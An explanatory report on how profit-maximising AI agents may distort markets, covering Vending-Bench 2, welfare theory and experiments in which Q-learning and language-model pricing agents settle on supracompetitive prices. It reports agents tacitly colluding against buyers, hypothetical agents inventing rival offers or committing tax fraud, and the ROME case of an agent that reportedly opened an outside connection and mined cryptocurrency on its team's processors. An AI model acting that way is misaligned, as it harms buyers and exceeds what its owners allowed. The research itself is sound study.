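# Market and economy-wide distortion by profit-maximising AI agents

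## What profit-seeking agents are and what counts as distorting a market

Profit-maximising AI agents are programs that run part of a business, such as its pricing, purchasing or trading, solely to make money for whoever deployed them. Companies have used simpler programs to set prices and trade shares for years. Agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also do the rest of a small firm's work, such as finding suppliers, negotiating with them and answering complaints. Whether these agents make markets work better or distort them is a question for competition authorities, financial supervisors, the platforms that host the agents and the people who profit from them.

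Andon Labs, a company that hands businesses over to AI systems to see what goes wrong, built *Vending-Bench 2* to test how well language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent gets $500, a spot in San Francisco that costs $2 a day, and one year, and it is scored only on its bank balance on the last day. It does work that a manager used to do. It searches for wholesalers, emails them, negotiates prices, and has to notice when a supplier is trying to cheat it. It also chooses what to stock and how much, moves goods from the storeroom to the machine, sets every price, and deals with customers who want refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and no human steps in.

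On the September 2026 leaderboard, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs. That is well below Andon Labs' estimate of roughly $63,000 for a strong human strategy, which is reported in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an outside description of the test. Agents have also run physical machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* lists seven in company offices, where agents made all the business decisions and sold more than $14,000 worth of goods.

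### Agent, owner and objective

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as ordering stock or setting prices, without a person approving each one. Some agents are small learning programs that handle only prices and profits. The vending-machine agent is a language-model agent, which means its decisions come from a large language model given written instructions (a prompt). *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines this type as one in which the language model chooses which tools to use and the results shape its next step. Without tools such as an email account or a way to pay, an agent can do very little to a market.

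The owner is the person or company that deploys the agent and receives its profit. Prompts can blur this by asking the model to play the owner. One that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published for a shop agent begins "You are the owner of a vending machine", but the model owns nothing and someone else keeps the profit. The owner is often not the firm that trained the model.

A profit objective is an instruction, or a reward in training, that measures success only in money. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, quote a well-known version: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Such an instruction omits nearly everything an employer takes for granted. It resembles what economists call an incomplete contract, one that cannot list every case in advance. Even the vending-machine prompt has such a gap. It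 counts only cash in the bank, so a loyal customer is worth nothing on the last day of the year, though a real owner would want to keep one.

An agent can do harm while following its owner's instructions exactly. Petersson (2026), co-founder of Andon Labs, gives the example of tax fraud in the talk *Vending-Bench*. Whoever gets away with tax fraud keeps more money, so a plain business objective rewards it even if nobody asked for it.

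An agent that pursues money without being asked to is a different problem. The usual example is an agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper on ROME, reports that a firewall on Alibaba's cloud flagged odd traffic from the team's training servers. The team matched the alerts to the agent's logs and found that it had opened a connection to an outside address and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although no task called for either. In a later public statement, the developers described a model that was meant to investigate abnormal processor use on a server and simulated a miner to create a suspicious process, all inside an isolated sandbox. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither establishes that the agent was trying to make money, so the case is weak evidence that agents seek profit unprompted. It does show that this problem needs a different remedy,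 because the owner was the one who lost computing power, and changing the owner's incentives would not have prevented that.

Plain error is more common than either, at least among the incidents that reach the news. Wang and colleagues examined 72 incidents in which agents of all kinds caused real-world harm. In 62 of them there was no attacker, and the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Few of these incidents involved markets, but they are a reason not to assume that every bad outcome is the result of strategy.

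### Why profit-seeking usually serves buyers

A profit-seeking seller with rivals has to offer something that buyers value more than its price. If the owner of one vending machine charges $4 for a can that costs $1, the owner of the next machine can take those customers by charging $3, and a third owner can take them by charging $2.

The formal version is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. As *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) states it, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if markets are complete (everything people care about has a price) and people would always like a little more of something. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no rearrangement could help one person without hurting another.

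To prove this, suppose some other arrangement left one person better off and nobody worse off. At the going prices, that person's new basket must cost more than their income, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least their income, so the new arrangement costs more in total than the whole economy earns. But firms are already making the largest profit possible at those prices, so no other production plan could earn the difference, and the arrangement is impossible.

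Profit maximisation is therefore a premise of the theorem. An agent that maximises profit is, on paper, exactly the firm that the textbook assumes. The weight rests on the words "at those prices", along with the assumption that buyers know what they are buying and that every cost has a price. In practical terms, profit-seeking serves buyers under four conditions:

- sellers face real rivalry;
- the information people trade on is honest;
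- no costs fall on outsiders;
- whoever causes a loss bears it.

The theorem also implicitly assumes that people choose for themselves. *Post-AGI Economies* notes that delegating choices to AI separates the chooser from the person whose welfare counts.

### What goes wrong when a condition fails

A distortion is a departure of prices, output or the use of resources from what a stated benchmark of fair competition would give. The benchmark must be stated because otherwise any price someone dislikes could be called a distortion. For pricing, the usual benchmark is the competitive price, which results when each seller maximises its profit in a single round, given its rivals' prices. If the vending machines on a street sell identical cans that cost $1 each, the competitive price is about $1. If the cans differ a little, the competitive price is higher, and charging it is not a distortion. The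 monopoly price is what one firm would charge if it controlled every machine on the street. Economists use a profit-gain index to measure where an agent's profits fall between the competitive and monopoly levels.

Prices stay high when sellers don't compete. Sellers who agree to keep prices high form a cartel. They can also keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, which is called tacit collusion. In both cases buyers face a supracompetitive price, meaning one held above the competitive price. No owner has to intend this, because two agents instructed to maximise profit both gain if they stop undercutting each other.

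An agent can use dishonest information to mislead the party it is dealing with. For example, it might invent a cheaper rival offer while bargaining, or promise a refund that it never sends, so that people make trades they would otherwise have refused. Dishonest information can also mislead a whole market. Market manipulation is trading or spreading information to move a price away from what it would otherwise be, and profiting from the move. Its victims include people who never dealt with the agent but trusted the price.

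An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it. If the vending agent buys from a supplier that is cheaper because it dumps waste in a river, the can still sells at a competitive price and the customers are content. Price data will not reveal this distortion.

The condition about losses fails when an agent holds too little property to pay for the harm it causes, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose an agent with $500 can take a gamble that earns $1,000 half the time and does $5,000 of damage the other half. If the law can reach only the agent's $500, the gamble is worth $250 on average to the owner (half of $1,000 less half of $500), but it loses $2,000 on average when all the damage is counted. When many agents take such gambles at once, they create instability, with sudden swings or failures that cause losses that others bear.

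### Transfers, deadweight losses and ordinary disruption

When a seller charges a high price, some of what buyers lose goes to the seller and the rest goes to nobody. Suppose four passers-by would pay at most $5, $4, $3 and $2 for a can that costs the seller $1. At a price of $1, all four buy, and together they are $10 better off. At $2.50, only three buy. The seller gains $4.50 that the buyers used to keep, which is a transfer. The fourth person walks away, and nobody gets the $1 of benefit from that can. That $1 is deadweight loss, the value lost when worthwhile trades no longer happen.

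An agent that knew each person's limit could charge $5, $4, $3 and $2. Everyone would buy, the deadweight loss would be zero, and the seller would take all $10 of the gains from trade. The outcome is Pareto efficient, but the buyers gain nothing. An official responsible for protecting consumers will consider that serious, while one who adds up everyone's gains will see no loss. More data on the agent won't settle their disagreement, because it is about whose gains matter, so it is better to state which standard applies before measuring.

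Harm to competitors is a poor guide to whether an agent is distorting a market. If an agent runs a vending machine at lower cost than a nearby kiosk and sells at prices the kiosk cannot match, the kiosk may close. The harm to its owner comes through prices, and customers gain what the kiosk loses. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses Joseph Schumpeter's phrase "creative destruction" for this process and lists it among the reasons that markets are good at innovation.

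A low price alone does not show whether an agent is competing or distorting the market. The agent might sell below cost until a rival kiosk closes and then raise its price, or it might be cheap because it ignores refund requests. Under a workable test, the agent is competing if it would still win when it had to cover its costs, tell the truth and pay for the damage it does.

### How agents might differ from human profit-seekers

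None of this is unique to AI, since people formed cartels and rigged prices long before computers. The case for giving AI agents separate attention rests on a few hypotheses about how they might behave differently from people.

AI agents differ from human profit-seekers most obviously in speed. Tomašev and colleagues note that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to oversee in real time. AI agents are also easier to improve all at once. A person who discovers a profitable trick passes it on slowly, if at all, whereas a firm can build it into every agent it runs.

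Reliance on shared models may matter more than either. Hadfield and Koh consider agents that shop on people's behalf and sometimes misjudge what those people want. These mistakes harm people directly by getting them the wrong goods. They can also cause prices to stop reflecting what people want, unless each buyer is small and the agents' errors are independent and average zero. For example, if 10,000 agents each misjudge the value of a product by about $1, independently, their average is off by about one cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, because many of the agents run on the same model, the average is off by about 50 cents, and adding more agents does not help.

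Fear of punishment can also restrain a human manager, who risks a fine, dismissal or, in some countries, prison for fixing prices. An agent has no career or liberty to lose, and as Hadfield and Koh point out, a court could collect damages from an agent itself only if the law first gave it assets to seize. The owner can still fear punishment if they know what the agent is doing, and training may instil scruples in a model that a fine could not.

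Some differences should favour buyers. Agents make it easy to compare offers, which an earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter lists as a force for stronger competition. In one model they cite, the mistakes of shopping agents push prices down enough to leave consumers better off. Evidence could also disprove any of the worrying hypotheses. For example, speed is not the problem if agents that reprice once a day reach the same prices as agents that reprice every second, and sharing models is not the problem if mixing different models in a market changes nothing.

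### Sealed and permeable markets

Whom agents can harm depends on where they trade. Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked digital markets in which agents deal with one another a "sandbox economy". They classify these economies by origin (deliberately designed or emergent) and by permeability, the extent to which the sandbox and the human economy outside can affect each other. An agent that cheats another agent commits real fraud if the market is permeable, but harms no one if it is impermeable. A crash among agents in a permeable market can also reduce people's savings.

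The vending simulation is sealed in the relevant sense, because its customers are simulated. The office machines are permeable, and so are the shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm where, as Petersson describes, agents advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired people. A test in a sealed market can show what an agent is disposed to do, but not what happens to the prices people pay.

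Permanently sealing agents off from the ordinary economy is not much of an option. Tomašev and colleagues call a fully sealed agent economy useless, since its value lies in what comes out of it. By default, they expect a vast, unplanned and permeable agent economy, which in effect means agents taking part in the ordinary one. They also stress that no single actor controls permeability. One platform can keep agents out, but that does little if its rivals let them in. Partial barriers remain possible, such as a separate currency for agents with supervised exchange into ordinary money.

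### The order of the questions

Anyone judging a profit-seeking agent, or a market full of them, can save effort by asking questions in order, such as whether a distortion exists before arguing over liability for it.

1. What is the benchmark, and whose losses count?
2. What does the agent do under test, with the instructions, information and tools it would really have?
3. Does the effect appear in real markets, once other causes of the same price movements are out of the way?
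4. Could it spread, through finance or through many owners' use of the same model, to the wider economy?
5. Who owns the agent, and can that owner see what it does and stop it?
6. Who has to pay for the harm under existing law, and do they have the money?
7. Which measure would remove the distortion for less than the distortion costs, and what would show that it had worked?

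## Measuring whether pricing agents hold prices above the competitive level

In a simulated market the tester chooses the costs and the demand, so the competitive price is a matter of arithmetic. The standard test of pricing agents relies on this. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave the test its usual form, and most later work either reuses their market or disputes what they concluded from it. The test has five steps:

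1. Choose a demand model, which gives each seller's sales at any set of prices.
2. Compute the competitive price, the monopoly price and the profit at each.
3. Let the agents set prices against one another, round after round, until their behaviour settles.
4. Compute the profit-gain index, Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).
5. Force one agent to cut its price for a round, and watch whether the other punishes it by cutting too.

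The first four steps measure how high prices are. The fifth looks for the reason, and most of the dispute is about that step.

### A worked example with two sellers

The basic market of 2020 has two sellers, and each unit costs them 1. A potential buyer takes one unit from one of them or buys nothing. Under logit demand, the model used here, buyers differ in taste, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses some customers but not all of them. Seller 1's share of the potential buyers is

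q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the quality of each product (2), and a₀ is the value of buying nothing (0, which makes the last term 1). The parameter μ (0.25) reflects how different the products seem to buyers. If both sellers charge 1.70, each exponent is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. Since e^1.2 is 3.32, each seller gets 3.32/7.64 = 0.435 of the buyers and earns 0.70 × 0.435 = 0.304 per potential buyer.

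At the competitive price, neither seller can earn more by changing its own price. Given the other's price, a seller's most profitable margin over cost is μ/(1 − q), where q is its share. At a price of 1.473, each seller's share is 0.471, so that margin is 0.25/0.529 = 0.473, the margin each already earns at a cost of 1. A single owner of both products would also count the sales that one product takes from the other, so its most profitable margin is μ/(1 − 2q) and its price is 1.925.

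| Both sellers charge | Share of buyers each | Profit each | Buyers' gain from trade | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.435 | 0.304 | 0.508 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.327 | 1 |

When the sellers raise their prices from 1.473 to 1.70, buyers lose 0.207 a round. The sellers together gain 0.163 of that. The remaining 0.044 is deadweight loss, because the share of people who buy nothing rises from 6% to 13%.

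Some researchers put prices into the formula instead of profits, which can give a different result. At a price of 1.70, the price version gives 0.50 and the profit version gives 0.71, because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price.

The accuracy of Δ also depends on the cost figure used to calculate it. If the two sellers charge 1.70 and tell an inspector that a unit costs them 1.26, the competitive price at that cost is 1.70, so the inspector calculates a Δ of zero even if their true cost is lower. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes simulations in which an audit missed high prices for this reason.

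### Why neither seller undercuts

When a rival charges 1.70, a seller's most profitable single price cut is to about 1.57, which raises its profit in that round from 0.304 to 0.321. The gain is small because the seller earns less from each customer it already had.

Now suppose the rival answers by charging the competitive price for good. The seller that cut then earns 0.223 a round instead of 0.304. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next round's profit relative to this one's. Staying at 1.70 is worth 0.304/(1 − δ) in total, and cutting is worth 0.321 + 0.223 × δ/(1 − δ). Staying is better when

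δ > (0.321 − 0.304) / (0.321 − 0.223) ≈ 0.17

Calvano and colleagues set the discount factor δ at 0.95, so even a far milder response would deter a price cut. A single round in which both sellers charge the competitive price costs the seller that made the cut 0.081, nearly five times what the cut earned. The monopoly price is harder to sustain because undercutting it earns more, but a δ of about 0.4 is still enough.

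High prices can therefore last among sellers that remember the past and care about the future. But by the same arithmetic, prices of 1.60 and 1.70 can both last, and so can the competitive price, so researchers run the experiment to find out whether a particular program will reach high prices.

### What Q-learning sellers did in 2020

The agents in those experiments used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. An action was one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. A situation was the pair of prices from the round before, so there were 225 situations and 3,375 estimates, which each agent kept in a table called Q. After charging price p in situation s, earning a profit of π and arriving in situation s′, the agent changes one entry:

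new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in s′]

The learning rate α sets how much the latest evidence counts. Say α is 0.15, both sellers are at 1.70, and the entry for staying there is 5.00, the highest for that situation. The new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.304 + 0.95 × 5.00), or 5.008. If both sellers kept that price forever, the entry would gradually rise towards 0.304/0.05 = 6.08. The formula contains no demand curve and no instruction to cooperate. The rival affects the entry only through its past prices and their effect on profit.

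An agent usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks at random to keep learning. The chance of a random pick after t rounds was e^(−βt). In the main experiment β was 0.000004, so the chance was still one half after about 173,000 rounds.

Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, the average Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the main experiment, Δ averaged 0.85 over 1,000 separate runs. The average fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, and was still 0.76 when one seller's costs were half the other's.

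One agent was then forced to cut its price. When both agents had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to roughly 1.54 in the next round, regardless of the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut lost money in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the agent that made it 3–4% of its long-run profit.

If punishment was holding prices up, they should have fallen when agents could not remember a price cut or gave little weight to later rounds, and they did. With δ at 0.35, Δ was 0.16, and rounding the competitive price up to the next available one would by itself give 0.12. Agents without memory also ended close to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned genuine tacit collusion without communicating or being told to collude.

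### Learning time, settings and rivals

These agents learned slowly. With α and β in the middle of their ranges, a run took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that German petrol stations change prices about once an hour, and at that pace 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, object that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's goals.

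Frick explains that Q-learning is slow because it updates one table entry at a time, and because there is no cooperation to learn while the rival is still pricing at random. He replaced the table with neural networks, which adjust their estimates for neighbouring prices together. Some pairs then settled on high prices within about 50,000 rounds, or just under six years of hourly pricing. Punishment made a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. The delay is therefore largely a weakness of Q-learning, though six years is still a long time for a shop to wait.

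A firm could train its agent in a simulation before using it. To test whether what an agent learned would carry over to an unfamiliar rival, Calvano and colleagues paired agents that had learned in different runs. Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose as the agents kept learning. It settled somewhat below 0.85 in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

Ordinary design choices also change the result:

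- **The number of prices.** Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had two Q-learning sellers move in turn. With few prices to choose from they reached collusive strategies, and with more they increasingly fell into cycles that were still above the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, went from 15 prices to 100 in the 2020 market, and the price version of the index fell from 0.64 to 0.24. That is a Δ of about 0.37, against 0.70 in the 2020 experiments with 100 prices. The two teams had different rules for ending training, which may explain part of the gap.
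- **Exploration.** *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning sellers that kept trying enough random prices did not collude at all.
- **Timing.** Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let sellers reprice at random moments. Agents without memory kept prices high only if they tended to move at the same time. Agents that could see the rival's current price colluded even when they moved separately.
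- **Entry.** When a competitor came and went at random in the 2020 experiments, Δ fell below 0.60, and undercutting paid in a sizeable fraction of cases.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel also object that the set-up commits every competitor to the same algorithm. A real rival might do something else, such as exploit the learner. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, list long training and easy exploitation as the main barriers to firms adopting such algorithms, and turned to language-model agents partly because these avoid both problems. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, found little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

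### Other learning algorithms mostly compete when goods are identical

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other standard learning algorithms in a market where undercutting is more profitable. The two sellers offer identical goods, and every buyer goes to the cheaper one. A unit costs 0.10 and nobody will pay more than 0.36. With 1,000 buyers and both sellers at 0.36, each earns 130. A seller that drops to the next price down, 0.347, earns 247, which is 90% more. In the 2020 market, the best cut from 1.70 raised a seller's profit by only 6%.

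Each algorithm played every other and a copy of itself, for ten million rounds and ten runs per pairing. With prices set in steps of 0.013, the competitive outcome is a small range of prices, up to 0.126. Of the 21 markets without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended in that range. The exception paired PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method, with a learner that plays the best reply to its rival's recent prices. Their market price ended 46% of the way from cost to the ceiling.

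UCB (upper confidence bound) picks the price with the highest average profit so far plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Five of its seven markets were competitive, but two UCB sellers facing each other stayed 93% of the way to the ceiling. This is probably because identical copies of a fixed rule tend to try the same prices at the same time, so they rarely collect data on what undercutting would earn. Conjeaud and colleagues list such symmetric play as a known cause of high prices between learners without memory.

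Prices fell faster when sellers used algorithms that work out, from the rival's price, what every other price would have earned. Some of the seven algorithms do this. When both sellers used one, prices reached the competitive region within 10,000 rounds. The median was 50,000 rounds when only one seller did, and about 640,000 when neither did. High prices observed early on may therefore be temporary.

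Q-learning was not among the seven, so these results do not overturn those of 2020. The harsher market alone does not explain the difference, since Calvano and colleagues still found a Δ above 0.77 when their two products were perfect substitutes. PPO, like Q-learning, optimises for long-run profit, yet it ended at competitive prices in five of its seven markets. An official can therefore infer very little about a firm's prices from the fact that it sets them with "reinforcement learning".

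### Telling punishment from poor learning

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that economists call collusion genuine when a scheme of rewards and punishments keeps prices up, and spurious when the algorithms fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Although buyers pay the same in both cases, Calvano and colleagues argued that the difference matters because firms would soon drop software that grossly failed to optimise, but would have no reason to drop software that was already doing about as well as it could.

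Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the market from the 2020 study, then froze the agents' Q-tables and checked them in several ways. The agents' average price index was 0.668. Converted to profits, this is close to the 2020 study's profit index (Δ) of 0.85, so the two studies were examining the same phenomenon.

| Check on the frozen agents | What they found |
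|---|---|
| Force one agent to cut its price for a round | The rival cut too in 1,013 pairs, and the first cut lost money in 946 |
| Force one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs |
| Repeat the forced cut with tables of random numbers | Prices returned to their old level in 70% of trials, against 99% for trained agents |
| Pair agents from different runs | The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 |
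| Play against a rival that charges a high price until someone undercuts it, then the competitive price for ever | 1,577 of 2,048 agents undercut it within four rounds |
| Compute the most profitable plan against the frozen partner | It earned 17.5% more than the agent's learned behaviour, on average |

The first row reproduces the 2020 result. The second makes punishment a much less likely explanation, because a seller has little reason to punish a rival for raising its price, although a rule that punishes every departure from the usual price is logically possible. The return to the old price is also weaker evidence of punishment than it seems. In 914 pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 situations, so any disturbance would have ended the same way. But a forgiving punishment scheme would also have that property, so this finding weakens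 the 2020 interpretation but does not disprove it.

The last row matters most because punishment holds a price up only if no plan of price cuts earns more than leaving the price alone, and here one usually did. Calvano and colleagues had estimated that agents lost only 0.2% on average by not playing the best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as covering single price changes, while their own covers whole plans. If so, both figures can be right. Training five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as in 2020, reduced the gain from such a plan to 10.4%. These agents deter a one-round price cut, but a rival that could plan ahead would still gain from a series of cuts. Frick's 36% also refers to one-round cuts, so the same doubt applies to it.

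High prices can also arise without any threat of punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that estimate a demand curve from past sales and then charge the price that looks best. Prices can end up too high if the estimate ignores the rival's price. In the two-seller example, a seller that raises its price from 1.473 to 1.70 alone loses 44% of its sales, but if both sellers do so, each loses only 8%. A seller whose data come mostly from periods when prices moved together will therefore conclude that raising its own price loses few sales. A test that forces one seller to cut its price would find no punishment in this case, even though buyers are overpaying.

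A tester therefore needs to force price rises as well as price cuts, and to run the same shocks on untrained copies of the agents, to see how much of the reaction is a response to undercutting. It also helps to retrain the agents without memory of past prices. If prices stay high, punishment cannot be the cause, because an agent cannot punish a price cut it does not remember. If prices fall once the agents explore more or can see what other prices would have earned, poor learning is the more likely explanation.

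The search for a profitable plan is the hardest part to apply to commercial software. With 225 situations, a computer can find the best plan exactly. For a larger system, the tester can train a new agent to earn as much as possible against the frozen one. If the new agent succeeds by undercutting, no effective threat was supporting the high price. If it fails, the threat may be real, or the new agent may be a poor learner. Any such test also covers only the situations the tester thought to try, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) warns that it can reveal very little about how an algorithm will price in the others.

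## What language-model agents do when they set prices

A language-model agent can set prices from its first day because it has already learned from its training text, which includes accounts of competition and price wars. When two language models compete in the market used in the 2020 experiments, their prices usually end up well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. The size of the gap depends on choices an owner could make without considering competition, such as one sentence in the prompt or the layout of the sales history.

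### Two sellers told to maximise long-run profit

Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set the price for each of two sellers over 300 rounds. Costs and demand matched the worked example in the previous section, so the competitive price was 1.473 and the monopoly price 1.925. In some runs they multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 or 10, in case the model treated $1.50 and $15 differently.

Each round, the model received its unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and up to 100 rounds of history showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. It did not receive the demand formula. The sellers could not communicate except through their prices, and nothing in the prompt revealed that the rival was a computer. Because a language model retains nothing between calls, it also wrote notes on its plans and insights to read in the next round.

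In every prompt, Fish and colleagues told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore. In one version, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they invited risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times, with both sellers using the same version.

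Both versions of the prompt led to supracompetitive prices. With the prompt that mentioned lower prices, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and profits corresponded to a Δ of about 0.55. With the other prompt, prices were substantially higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with each prompt whether pricing below the competitor would typically sell more, the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the difference in prices did not come from a difference in knowledge.

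In theory, agents told to prefer earlier profit to later profit should set lower prices, because future punishment matters less to them. When Fish and colleagues added such an instruction to the prompt that mentioned lower prices, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685.

Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand fluctuated randomly, when one product was better than the other, and when the two sellers had different prompts. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79 and Δ was about 0.43, lower than with GPT-4 but still far above the competitive level.

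They also tried auctions in which two bidders value an item equally and the higher bid wins. Competition should push both bids up to the full value and leave no profit. In practice, profit depended largely on the wording of the agents' prompts. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, nearly a quarter of what two perfectly colluding bidders could each earn. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%.

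### Fear of a price war

The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars, but a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choice. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, or about 9% of the difference between the competitive and monopoly prices.

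When the researchers implanted sentences about undercutting and erased the insights in the same way, prices fell by 0.038. The content of the plans therefore affects prices, not just the erasure, though by a modest amount in a single round.

To see whether agents actually retaliate, Fish and colleagues estimated how each price depends on the previous round:

price = constant + A × own previous price + B × rival's previous price

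With the prompt that led to higher prices, A was 0.484 and B was 0.103. With the other prompt, A was 0.280 and B was 0.022. The positive B means that agents tend to follow a rival's price down as well as up, and A means that the reaction fades over several rounds.

These reactions are weak. The earlier one-round cut from 1.70 to 1.57 earns the first seller an extra 0.017. With the higher-priced prompt, the rival's price falls by about 0.013 in the next round and then recovers, which costs the first seller roughly 0.014 in total. With the other prompt, the cost is about 0.002. On these averages the cut is still profitable, although the estimates for the higher-priced prompt are too imprecise to be sure. The regression also covers only ordinary price movements, and an agent that just imitates its rival would produce the same pattern. Fear of a price war may therefore keep prices up more than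 actual punishment does.

### How deployment changes the outcome

Bichler and colleagues compared two deployments in the harsher market described earlier, where the goods are identical and every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. In the first, much like that of Fish and colleagues, the model sets one price each round after receiving a history of past rounds that includes the rival's prices. In the second, the model is called only once every 25 or 50 rounds. It receives a summary of its own results, without the rival's prices, and assigns a probability to each price on a list. A program then draws prices at random using those probabilities until the next call. The second deployment is much cheaper because it makes fewer calls, so a shop selling low-value goods might choose it for that reason alone.

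When both sellers used the first deployment, buyers kept 15% of the gains from trade. When both used the second, prices fell close to cost and buyers kept 95%.

Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in the market from the 2020 experiments, starting from the first deployment. Having the model choose from a list of prices, or assign probabilities to them, left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each roughly halved the index. Doing both lowered it further, and the complete second deployment brought it to 0.13. Shortening the detailed history did not lower it. Each variant had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the ranking of the effects is more reliable than their exact sizes.

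The agents' notes suggest why information matters more than the form of the answer. When the agents saw a detailed history and their rival's prices, they discussed the rival's behaviour in 96–99% of their notes. They did so in only 3–6% when they saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden, and wrote instead about which of their own prices had earned money.

The low-priced deployment can also be profitable. Against four standard learning algorithms, it took 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. Even an owner who doesn't care about buyers may therefore have a reason to choose it, at least while rivals use slower software.

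### One agent holds the price up and another undercuts it

Pairing different deployments does not simply produce prices halfway between the two. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that named single prices with one that assigned probabilities every round. They did this in the identical-goods market, where competitive prices go up to 0.126 and nobody pays more than 0.36.

When both agents could see each other's prices, the single-price agent settled at 0.36 and stayed there. Over the last 100 rounds, the other agent matched that price two-thirds of the time. In the remaining rounds, it priced one step lower and took every buyer. Together the agents earned 98% of what a monopolist would, and 66% of their profit went to the agent that undercut.

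Hiding the anchor's prices from the second agent lowered the average price to 0.26, still about twice the top of the competitive range. The second agent learned from its own sales that buyers would pay high prices, and followed the anchor up. The anchor occasionally undercut it to win back buyers, then returned to a high price. Bichler and colleagues call this cycle "anchor-and-harvest". Hiding prices had a much larger effect when neither seller could see the other's prices.

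This can happen even with a simple rival. One program raised its price by a step after any sale and lowered it after a round without one. The language-model agent began matching the program's price in round 3. Ties gave both of them sales, so the program kept raising its price, and both reached the ceiling in round 21. All of these are single runs, so they show what can happen but not how often.

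### Mixing models from different vendors

Competing firms may buy their agents from different vendors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four-seller markets using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning at the lowest setting. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price in these markets is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

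| Sellers in the market | Average price | Δ | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
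| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

In the all-GPT market, the average price was well above the monopoly level, and so many buyers left that profits were low. This made Δ negative, which can be mistaken for fierce competition, so a tester needs to check prices as well as profits.

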